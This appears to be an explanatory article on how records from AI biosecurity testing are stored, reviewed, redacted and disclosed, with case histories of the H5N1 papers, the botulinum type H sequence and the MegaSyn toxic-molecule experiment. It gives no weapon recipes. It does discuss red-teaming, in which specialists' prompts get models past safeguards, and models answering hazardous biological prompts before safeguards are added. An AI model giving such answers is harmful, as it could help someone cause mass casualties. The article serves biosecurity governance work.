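# Hazardous records from AI biosecurity testing: how they are stored, who may read them and what is disclosed

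## What the records contain and why they are hard to handle

AI biosecurity testing measures how much an AI model could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before they release a new model. Government institutes and specialist organisations also run their own. The public normally sees only a passage about the results in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

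Each test run also leaves a trajectory, the full record of that run: the prompts, the model's reasoning and answers, its tool calls (commands it sent to other software), the files it made and the grader's notes. Trajectories are the evidence for the system card's claims. Some also hold novel hazardous content, meaning information that could help cause serious harm and that, as far as reviewers can tell, nobody has published. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, testers run many biological evaluations before the developer adds safeguards, so a trajectory can contain answers that the released model would refuse to give.

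### How the tests run

The Forum divides the tests into benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies. It counts tests of software-using agents as benchmarks, but they produce very different records from the other benchmarks.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to every model so that they can compare the scores. If the questions are multiple-choice, the record of a run is mostly a list of letters and an answer key, and the only sensitive part may be the questions. If the questions are open-ended, the record includes pages of prose. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave an open-source model 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons and obtained 942 prompt-response pairs, which 15 specialists rated by hand. The paper omits the 124 prompts that drew the riskiest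 answers. It also omits the model's name, because the model refused only about 8% of the prompts and the team thought publicity for it could be hazardous.

In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries to find out what they can get a system to do. A specialist questions the model and chooses each new question based on the last answer, so no two sessions are alike. The transcript records both sides of the conversation, and the specialist's messages can be more sensitive than the model's because a virologist's follow-up question shows which detail matters, and anyone who reads a prompt that got past a safeguard can reuse it.

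In a controlled study, one group of people attempts a written or laboratory task with the AI model, and another group attempts it with ordinary resources such as internet search. The researchers then compare how well the groups did. The study produces chat logs, and it also produces written plans or laboratory results that mix what the model supplied with what the participants already knew.

An agent is a language model that operates software by itself, running programs and reading the results until it submits an answer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks for agents, developed mainly at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The agent receives written instructions and a workspace with a command line, the programming language Python and, for two of the tasks, web search. A program then checks its submission against fixed criteria. In one task, the submission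 is a script for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. Eight models attempted each task ten times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run has its own record of commands, failed attempts and intermediate files, though some records are very short because three of the eight models refused the most sensitive task every time.

The human comparison in the same project also produced records. Biologists spent 175 hours on the tasks, and the team relied partly on a freelance platform's screenshot feature to make sure that none of them used AI. Screenshots taken while an expert works on a dual-use problem (one whose solution can serve both good and bad purposes) may be as hazardous as anything the models wrote, and they are easy to leave off a list of what to protect.

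### Information hazards and attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, which matters for test records because language models can produce instructions that sound confident but are wrong. Such instructions are not information hazards in Bostrom's sense, but a reviewer often cannot tell at a glance whether the instructions in a record are correct.

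Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which are dangerous specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, which are general ideas that are dangerous because a capable reader can work out the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is dangerous.

An attention hazard is a risk created by drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even if the idea is already public and no details are given. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary has to find the promising ones, so anyone who points to a few shortens the search. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) give a real example in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*. In a 1999 message, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that such weapons were simple to produce.

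A visible effort to hide something can also attract attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. For whoever keeps test records, this means that a folder's name, a heavily blacked-out page, or the mere news that a model produced something too dangerous to show can be a hazard.

### Published, assembled or new

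Much of what a trajectory contains is published fact of the kind found in textbooks or review articles. Copying it into a file adds little danger beyond the attention hazard of having selected it, but that hazard still matters. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits citations at one point because each additional link to public but dangerous material makes the technical details slightly easier for everyone to find.

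Published facts assembled in a new way are harder to classify. Each statement may have a source, but nobody has put them together in that order for that purpose. Ackerman and colleagues built their question set around this gap, choosing questions that an ordinary search could not easily answer. They recorded the reason for each: the information was possibly not on the web, the question needed analysis as well as searching, the search would have taken hours, or it gave a wrong answer. In all but the first case, the facts may all be public, and the model does the work of finding and analysing them.

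*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares misuse to a puzzle. One piece matters less while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most. In every case, a piece's importance depends on what it adds to the information already widely available. By that reasoning, an assembled plan can be more useful to someone with bad intentions than a single new fact, because it fills many gaps at once.

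Designs and ideas count as new if they appear in no publication. New ones were rare in the pilot by Ackerman and colleagues, where the average novelty score was 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 1 means exact repetition of existing facts, and 2 means mostly repetition. Answers the model made up entirely score 0, which lowers the average. The figure is for one unnamed model, and an average is a poor guide to the few answers at the top of the scale.

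Test designers have begun to ask models for methods that have not been published. In March 2024, Bakerlee and Alexanian observed that red-teaming had so far looked at whether models make known routes to harm easier to access. They said that models' ability to generate ideas for new weapons could be hazardous even to discuss. One of the tasks in *ABC-Bench* has no published protocol. Models did worse on it than on the two tasks with well-documented methods, but those that attempted it still scored above the median human expert. A successful run leaves a record of a method that the literature does not describe.

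The boundaries between these kinds are unclear, and Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw clear lines around dangerous biological information. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, still uses a similar division. It has project leaders state in advance whether their work is likely to discover unknown types of hazard, create new instances of known types or amplify existing hazards.

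### Checking whether an output is new and correct

A reviewer has to settle both points, because a response adds little if it is wrong or if everyone can look it up. In the pilot by Ackerman and colleagues, for example, the specialists scored each response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety, in addition to the novelty score. When more than one specialist rated the same response, the team discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from the median.

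A quarter of the novelty scale is 1.25 points, so if most raters give an answer a 2 and one microbiologist gives it a 4, the 4 is discarded. The team reports that this moved the medians by less than 2%, which is reassuring for grading a whole model. But the rule is wrong for deciding what to do with a single file, because the dissenter may be the only person who recognised what the model had written.

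The easiest way to check whether an idea is new is to search the literature, but a search can only prove that the idea is old. If the search finds nothing, the idea may be new, someone may have published it in other words, or others may have had it and kept quiet. A precise query can also reveal the idea to whoever operates the search engine or database, and it may stay in their logs for years.

Outside experts catch more problems, but involving them means more people read the records. Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage even small, careful groups from looking for new threats, partly because it is hard to judge who is trustworthy. They cite Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. They also ask anyone with a concrete concern to keep the details out of web forms and emails and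 to arrange a more secure channel first.

Routine project management also creates extra copies. In the bacterial pilot, 12 specialists worked online from a database that displayed all its items at once. Three others tried a prototype, and the team prepared backup copies of the database for them in case the prototype failed. It did have faults, and all three eventually switched to the backups. The hazardous answers therefore existed in more places, though nobody had been careless.

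Only laboratory work can settle whether a design functions, and that work may create the hazard being investigated. A positive result also turns a guess into a proven method. Harmless stand-ins can show that a general method works, but not that a particular new design does. To test whether a model's robot scripts worked outside simulation, Liu and colleagues had the robot assemble the control DNA that comes with a commercial kit. All three attempts succeeded, a better rate than in simulation. The most frequent faults were errors in the robot's command language, such as a wrong name for a piece of labware, and the model consistently fixed them in one step when given the error message.

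The robot experiment is also relevant to answers that fail a check, since some of them would pass with one correction. A grader who writes down that correction makes the file more dangerous than the model's answer alone.

Skipping the checks does not solve the problem. Lewis and colleagues argue that excessive caution can make it harder to find out how serious a hazard is, because fewer people can test the claim. They consider uncertainty about a hazard a reason for caution, but they also place a high value on information that reduces it. A reviewer who is unsure about a file therefore has reason both to restrict it and to show it to someone else.

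### The decisions in a record's life

First, a person or a program flags a trajectory as possibly hazardous. Unflagged files stay where the testing software put them, with whatever access the project team has. Flags also need careful handling. *Data hazards in synthetic biology*, which describes a set of warning labels for data projects, acknowledges that without safeguards such labels can act as attention hazards, meaning they can draw people to the dangerous material.

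Storing a record means deciding where to keep it, how many copies to allow and who can open them. A single test may involve a developer, an outside evaluator and freelance experts, each holding part of the record. Reviewers then determine what the record contains, which is difficult because they must judge whether the information is new and correct. Redaction means removing specified parts before a wider audience sees the record, while the holder keeps or destroys the original.

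Many published accounts of chemical and biological tests give too little detail for third parties to judge the quality of the work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, therefore sets out 28 criteria for describing these tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* generally recommends publishing high-level findings, but warns that a finding that confirms a specific new threat may be too sensitive to publish. Access can also extend beyond the developer without being open to everyone. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. In 2026, some test transcripts also reached journalists.

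Holders delete a record at the end of its retention period, the time for which they must or may keep it. Deletion removes the hazard only if every copy is deleted, and it also removes the evidence for the reported result. The right time to delete is hard to set in advance. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous over time, for example when a technique it depends on gets much cheaper, so a file that seemed tolerable at the time of the test may seem more dangerous five years later.

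### An invented trajectory

The table describes a hypothetical run in which an agent with web search and a programming workspace receives a planning task before the developer has added any safeguards. A specialist then grades the result.

| Part | What it holds | Kind of content |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Instructions to plan work with a pathogen on an official control list, and the criteria for a good answer | Published facts, with some attention hazard in the choice of pathogen |
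| Reasoning | A comparison of three approaches, the grounds for dropping two of them, and the first sketch of an unpublished change to one step | Assembled facts and a new idea |
| Tool calls | Eleven literature searches, a short program with its result files, one error and its repair | Published and assembled facts |
| Output | A plan in twelve steps: nine restate published work, two combine separate papers, one is the unpublished change | All three kinds |
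| Grader's notes | Novelty 2 out of 5 for the whole plan and 4 for the changed step; accuracy of that step left open; a correction to a different step; a request for a second opinion | Assembled facts, comments on the new idea, and a correction that the model did not supply |

The grader searched two databases for the changed step and found nothing, and no laboratory has tried it. If the step works, it is novel hazardous content, but if it doesn't, the most harmful item in the file may be the grader's correction. Blacking out the changed step, which is the twelfth in the output, would still leave a sketch of it in the reasoning and a comment on it in the notes. Even without those, a specialist who read the eleven searches in order might arrive at the same idea.

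## Bird flu and botulinum toxin: two attempts to withhold biological findings

In 2011, two teams of virologists made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals, and the first plan was also to redact the findings. In 2013, a state laboratory in California reported a new toxin but left its genetic sequence out of the papers. Neither case involved AI. In both, the people who wanted to keep the details from the public also had to get them to the scientists who needed them, and sharing the details proved harder than withholding them.

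### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a type of avian influenza that rarely passes between people but often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite a World Health Organization (WHO) count of 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious in ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

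The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, read both manuscripts that autumn. In December, it recommended that the journals publish the findings (the idea, in Bostrom's terms) without the details that would let a reader recreate the viruses (the data). NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), written the following March, gives the reasons. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and the board wanted health officials to know that it could. But it believed that the details would enable others to build such a virus.

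The recommendation was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service.

The plan also required giving the full text to scientists who track bird flu, because they could use the omitted details to recognise worrying changes in samples from the field. No system for doing that existed, and the law made it hard to create one. NSDD-189, a presidential directive from 1985, leaves the results of basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies them. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, the only options were therefore open publication and classification. Classification was impractical because both teams had worked in an unclassified environment.

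The only way to avoid that choice was export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technical information to foreigners. The law applies once someone withholds information for security reasons, and CTV News reported that it would have made the omitted parts of the two papers impossible to share. This was a serious flaw, because many officials who might have used the details worked in countries where H5N1 was already circulating. The Dutch government also tried to apply export controls to the influenza research.

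In February 2012, the WHO held a technical meeting at which the authors presented unpublished data and clarified several points. The meeting's panel favoured full publication, according to the medical news site MDedge. Both teams revised their manuscripts, and NSABB met on March 29 and 30 to review the new versions, question the authors and hear a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's paper, it voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

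The two sides disagreed about the facts. The majority did not think that the viruses in the papers were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They added that Fouchier's paper must not include any more information that would help someone build a virus with both properties. The minority concluded from the same manuscript that his viruses did spread that way and appeared to be as lethal as the natural strain. A lone reviewer judging an AI model's output should expect similar trouble, since 18 specialists could not agree on what a paper showed even with the authors in the room.

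The board's reversal is weak evidence that the details were safe. The manuscripts had changed and the board had new information, but redaction, its preferred alternative, had also turned out to be unworkable. Kawaoka thought members had changed their minds because they better understood the public health value of the work, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. But one member told reporters after the meeting that the board would have preferred to stick with redaction.

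Both papers were eventually published in full. The decision was formally up to the authors and journals, but they would have found it hard to ignore a federal board and the agency that had funded the work. Withholding delayed the papers from December until at least the end of March, and researchers also paused this type of influenza work under a moratorium. Nobody has shown that the delay prevented any misuse, and any protection it gave ended when the papers were published.

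### The botulinum sequence

Botulinum toxin, which the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* produces, is the most poisonous substance known. By 2013, scientists had identified seven types, A to G, and the US government stockpiled antitoxins against them. That October, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported finding an eighth, type H, in a baby with botulism. The team believed no available antitoxin worked against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but its editors let the team withhold this one. The journalist Helen Branswell reported that the editors planned to publish the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

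Many readers thought the US government had made this decision. An editorial in the journal stated that a government committee had reviewed and approved the submission of the papers. Korch (2014) corrected this on behalf of the Department of Health and Human Services in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, explaining that officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. California's health department had also told the media that it acted at federal agencies' request, but later retracted the claim. The fullest account is GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), an investigation by National Public Radio (NPR). David Hooper, one of the journal's editors, told NPR that the plan had been Arnon's idea.

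The evidence came from the discoverers' own experiments, and not everyone found it convincing. Eric Johnson, who had studied the bacterium for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, questioned in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014) whether the team had checked that its antitoxins were effective. He also pointed out that the strain produced two toxins at once, so it was hard to tell which had killed the mice. The team's results showed that combinations of existing antitoxins protected the animals. To Johnson this suggested a hybrid of types A and F, but he could not test the idea without the strain or the sequence, and Arnon had refused him both.

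The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011, and officials from several agencies asked again at a meeting with Arnon in May 2012. They wanted to know whether the stockpiled antitoxins would work against the new toxin. That September, an NIH official wrote to Arnon that he was ready to declare defeat. The CDC finally received the strain in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher at Hannover Medical School in Germany, asked for the sequence several times and said that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel argued that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnostic tests, which could not identify a patient poisoned by the new toxin.

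A public body held the sequence, so freedom-of-information law was a problem. Arnon warned the editors that anyone could request the sequence under California's Public Records Act, and he encouraged them to write an editorial in support of withholding it, in case of a legal dispute. NPR obtained its copies of the internal correspondence under the same Act. Arnon also worried about hackers, and his team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. Deleting emails may have protected the sequence, but it could also have removed part of the record of how the team handled it.

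Within a year of getting the strain, the CDC found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked against its toxin, as Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* reported in December 2014. Tests in mice and in cultures of nerve cells gave the same result. The toxin was a natural hybrid, and the part that the immune system recognises closely resembled type A. The CDC and its Wisconsin partners published the full study in June 2015. Its first author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that the Californians had used an older military antitoxin that might have lost potency, though she called this a guess.

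Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues published the sequence on December 11, 2014, in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*. Most of the team worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, but Rummel was also an author. The agency knew of the CDC's early results and consulted the CDC before publishing. The team had to sequence the genome again because the original data had never been shared.

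The discoverers have not fully accepted this conclusion. In *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin* (2016), Fan, Barash and colleagues reported that existing antitoxins neutralise the toxin only at very high ratios of antitoxin to toxin, and they still called it type H. Dover, Barash and colleagues also called it type H in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (2021), the California laboratory's own publication of a complete genome. The name and the dose remain in dispute, but independent testing refuted the original reason for secrecy, that no antitoxin worked.

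The sequence was withheld from the public for about 14 months after the discovery was announced. Keeping the strain from the CDC for more than two years was probably more harmful, because work on an antitoxin would have started late if the toxin had been as dangerous as the team feared. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a weapon, and an Army toxin specialist who knew Arnon said he did not know whether the fears were justified. Lewis and colleagues judge that the worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and that the benefits of at least limited disclosure may have outweighed the risks.

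Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of NSABB, reviewed the case in a commentary published with the CDC study. He praised the journal for publishing the warning while withholding the sequence, but thought that other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps before the papers appeared. Rules on dangerous agents already allowed vetted laboratories to receive it. Keim argued that these laboratories could also have received the sequence confidentially, under an agreement like those scientists sign when exchanging materials. To stop researchers from using secrecy against their rivals, he suggested having a neutral third party hold the data or requiring their release after a set time. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, now runs a similar access scheme for data on AI-designed toxins.

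### Openness and restraint

Almost everyone in these disputes agreed that some scientists needed the details, but they disagreed about how many did and whether anyone could inform those scientists without making the details public.

Supporters of open publication argue that defenders can't prepare for a threat they know only in outline. NSABB's majority thought the H5N1 data could improve surveillance and guide decisions about vaccine stockpiles. They also feared that other countries would think the United States was keeping useful health information to itself. The six dissenters considered the benefits real but distant and the risk immediate. They replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so the data could even draw attention away from more important mutations, and that existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible virus before it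 had spread.

Openness also exposes mistakes. The botulinum case is good evidence for this, since secrecy prevented others from checking the claim that had justified it. But checking the claim took only a few specialist laboratories, so an advocate of restraint can accept that Arnon was wrong to refuse the CDC and still think he was right to leave the sequence out of print. However, the person holding the secret may be competing with the people who want to check the claim. The journal's editors had expected Arnon to share his data with reputable scientists, but they had no arrangement to make sure he did.

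In a 2001 case, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations modified the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. This raised the worry that a similar change might help smallpox, a related virus, escape its vaccine. The Australian government decided publication was safer, largely because another team might otherwise make a comparable change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics thought the information could only do harm. Lewis and colleagues don't settle the dispute, but they argue that the case for disclosure must be stronger when the worst outcome threatens civilisation than when it is a new poison.

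Withholding information can make sense even if a good laboratory would soon rediscover it. When the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, Lewis and colleagues accept the common objection that a capable enemy will find the information anyway. Sharing an easily discovered fact then helps defenders and tells the adversaries little. If the adversaries are numerous and unskilled, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery themselves, and publication removes that obstacle.

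Delay is easier to reverse than publication, because nobody can take back a published sequence. One of the journal's reviewers for the botulinum papers opposed printing them without the sequence, because the reviewer thought they would then have little value for medicine or defence. The reviewer also thought immediate release was too risky, and proposed waiting a year or two for countermeasures and then publishing everything. Fouchier, whose own paper had been through the same argument, also asked why the botulinum team was in a hurry. Hooper answered that the scientific community needed to know about the toxin promptly. A delay protects people only if someone uses the time to develop a defence, and the CDC could not start doing so for more than two years.

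Both policies can create attention hazards. Lewis and colleagues report that Japan took the Geneva protocols' ban on biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Japan then developed and used its own. A late public quarrel over whether to suppress a paper can also draw attention to it. NSABB concluded that institutions should identify these problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready to print. The review procedure that Atanda and colleagues designed for RAND also starts before the research.

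In the meantime, journal editors made the decisions. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who edited the journal *mBio* and served on NSABB, told NPR that journals were handling such papers case by case and without enough expertise. He and several other editors wanted a national board to assess the papers, though he admitted that nobody knew how to guarantee access for scientists with a legitimate need.

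### US rules since 2012

The US government issued a new policy on dual-use research of concern on March 29, 2012, the first day of NSABB's second review in the H5N1 dispute. The term means life-science research that someone could misapply, with little or no change, to do serious and widespread harm. The policy focused on the risks of ongoing and future federally funded projects. In October 2014, the Obama administration suspended funding for some gain-of-function studies, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties. Further policies followed in 2014, 2017 and 2024.

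The dual-use rules relied mainly on lists. As Lewis and colleagues described them in 2018, the rules applied only to projects that involved one of seven types of experiment and used an organism from a specified set. Hazardous work could easily fall outside both lists.

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". The order suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a new policy. The government completed that policy, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), on July 20, 2026. It replaces the 2024 rules and covers any biological agent, not only listed ones.

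The new policy prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making an agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as increasing its ability to spread, if the consequences for society could be serious. Projects that might have such a result can receive funding only after an independent body reviews them. Scientists who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such work can make them ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised such experiments, reads the ban as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

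In early October 2026, the system is only partly in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, keeps flagged projects on hold until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. It sets deadlines of 90 days for the body and 120 days for the guidance, which would fall in mid-October and mid-November if counted from July 20. The policy itself allows 180 days for the guidance, or until mid-January 2027. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news feature, reports that about 40 projects that agencies paused in 2025 were still on hold in September, roughly half of them related to tuberculosis. It also reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours tighter oversight, thinks the vague wording could make the rules too lax or too strict.

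The policy changes less about publication than its title suggests. A funded project's safety plan can include limits on sharing information and advance notice to journals. Journals need only "consider" setting up special reviews, so authors and editors still make most decisions about what to print, as they did in 2013.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences does not prohibit purely computational research, even research to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent in the laboratory. For work that stays on a computer, the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)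 contrasts this approach with a funding ban.

The binding duties also fall on federal agencies and on researchers and institutions that seek or receive federal life-science funding. A private AI developer without such funding is at most "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in September 2026 that no US government policy requires anyone to assess advanced AI models for biological risks (quoted in Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). A developer that voluntarily tests a model and obtains a dangerous design can therefore keep the design on file without breaking the new policy. The ban on federal funding becomes relevant only when someone proposes to build the design.

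## The MegaSyn experiment: 40,000 toxic molecules on a company computer

In 2021, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, was in a similar position with chemical weapons instead of biological ones. The company looks for treatments for rare and neglected diseases. Its program MegaSyn designs new molecules and predicts how each would act in the body, including whether it would be poisonous. One night the company used MegaSyn to look for poisons, and in under six hours the program listed about 40,000 molecules. It predicted that many would be more toxic than VX, a nerve agent that kills by paralysing the muscles, including those used for breathing.

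### A talk for an arms-control conference

The idea came from an invitation to speak at a conference on research that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps run the conference every two years. For 2021 it asked Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, to talk about how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery. Ekins told NC State (2023), the university whose campus houses the company, that the invitation was "a legitimate request to do something we had never considered".

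*The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024) reproduces the email that started the work. Ekins sent it to his colleague Fabio Urbina on August 27, only 16 days before the conference opened, to ask for examples of misuse. He wrote that he was "totally open to ideas because its all virtual" and suggested the nerve agent VX. The company already had a project, funded by a US defence agency, on how the body breaks down nerve agents.

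MegaSyn normally avoids toxic molecules. Urbina reversed this and left the program running overnight. In Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Ekins said he had expected a few molecules that looked like VX. The program produced thousands, along with VX itself and several other known chemical weapons, none of which were in its training data. Urbina told the technology site The Verge that he was most surprised by how many molecules the program rated as more toxic than VX.

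The company did not make or test any of the molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the two men wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and they decided not to narrow the list further, even by computer. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told the magazine they were right to stop once they could show the threat was real.

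### The file and its copies

Urbina opened the file at about noon the next day. He and Ekins told Radiolab that they had thought about deleting it. Instead, Urbina encrypted the list and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. The programme's host said the list was being held in reserve in case someone else recreated the molecules and started making them.

That protection came after the two men first looked at the results. They had already searched a public chemistry database to find out whether the top-ranked molecules were new. If they searched online, some of the structures may still be in the database operator's logs, and neither man has explained how they ran the search. The accounts of the computer also differ. Urbina said he had used a 2015 Mac, but he and his co-authors wrote in their published commentary that the program ran on an in-house server. A program can leave working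 files on the machine that runs it, and neither account mentions clearing the machine.

Ekins and Urbina looked through at least the top of the list and decided to keep the specifics out of the conference talk. They don't say whether their later co-authors saw any of the molecules.

Ekins has never reported deleting the file. In his July 2024 slides, he still described deletion as something the company could do: "We can erase the virtual molecules". He gives no retention period or date for reviewing the decision, and he mentions no one else who could open the file if Urbina left.

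### Publication and the requests that followed

Urbina told The Verge that the team went back and forth over whether to publish. They didn't want to give anyone the idea. But they found no published discussion of the problem, and they thought that if they could do this, an adversary might already be considering it.

Two arms-control specialists joined the commentary as co-authors only after the conference talk: Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist at King's College London who studies biological threats, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. By then Ekins and Urbina had chosen the target, generated the list and described the result to an international audience.

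Ekins says in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the manuscript before the team submitted it. The review was useful but not independent, because the laboratory had invited the talk and employed a co-author. Ekins mentions no consultation with the US government before publication.

*Science* rejected the commentary, and the team sent it to *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The team had already removed details they thought risky, but the editors and reviewers asked them to cut more. The published version outlines the approach and doesn't list the new molecules. Reviewers could see the details of the method, but Ekins doesn't say what happened to the fuller drafts.

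After five months of this, the journal published the commentary by accident in March 2022. Ekins, in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, recalls that the authors found out when blogs picked it up, before they could give journalists a release date as planned. To make up for the mistake, the journal made the commentary free to read for a month, which gave it a larger audience. Ekins thought the war in Ukraine also drew attention to it. The authors and the journal had controlled the text carefully but lost control of the publicity, which is itself an attention hazard when the text warns about a new way to look for poisons.

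Strangers and other scientists then emailed the company to ask for the molecules. That same month, Ekins and some of his team briefed officials from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council in a video call. The officials asked whether the information was locked away, and then whether they could have it. Ekins refused, and they accepted his answer. He told Radiolab that handing over the list would be like showing a red flag to a bull, because chemists would look for the molecules that were easiest to make.

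The refusal was striking because the company got most of its operating money from grants. NCBiotech's *Collaborations Pharmaceuticals Featured in New Netflix Documentary, Highlights Risks of AI* puts its federal funding at close to $17 million since 2016. Ekins also met with the CIA, the Defense Department and the State Department, and he reports a phone call from the FBI. He hasn't said whether any of them also asked for the file.

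Ekins, like Arnon with the botulinum sequence, decided who could check his own discovery. He had a better reason to refuse than Arnon did, since nobody needed the list to treat a patient. But because he refused, no outside chemist could examine the claim that had made the story famous.

### Would any of the molecules work?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, found the commentary "a little bit too alarmist". She told Radiolab that identifying a molecule is a long way from producing a weapon. Scientists in past weapons programmes often failed even when they tried small changes to known agents. She compared the list to the ingredients for very elaborate cakes, which only a top chef with a full kitchen could bake. Margaret Kosal, a specialist in weapons proliferation, argues similarly in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*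 (2024) that making and safely handling a known agent is hard, and that a new one whose properties nobody has studied is harder.

The computational scientist von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, went further and called virtually all of the designs "very likely to be practically useless". He argued that a weapon needs more than toxicity, and that the software can't reliably judge whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost. He also saw no demand for new nerve agents, because the old ones are lethal enough and existing antidotes would work just as well against new ones. He worried that frightening headlines would lead to rules that hinder medical research without stopping anyone. He hadn't seen the list either, so his verdict rests on general knowledge of the field.

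Part of this criticism came from inside the project. Invernizzi also co-wrote *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), a review of the conference series. It describes the experiment as a wake-up call but says it should be seen in a wider context, citing a critique by Marc-Michael Blum titled "No chemical killer AI (yet)". Anyone who wanted a chemical weapon would find it easier to use an agent that people already know how to make.

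The researchers concede much of this. Urbina told The Verge that the predictions were unverified, that some would be false positives and that he didn't expect AI-driven chemical warfare any time soon, but he still feared that some of the molecules really were more potent than VX. When asked what the exercise was worth without laboratory work, Ekins replied that finding VX and its close relatives was validation enough, and a reason to stop. *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) returned to the subject that July in the same journal. In his 2024 talk, Ekins pointed out that earlier dual-use cases, including mousepox and H5N1, had all required someone to make something physical.

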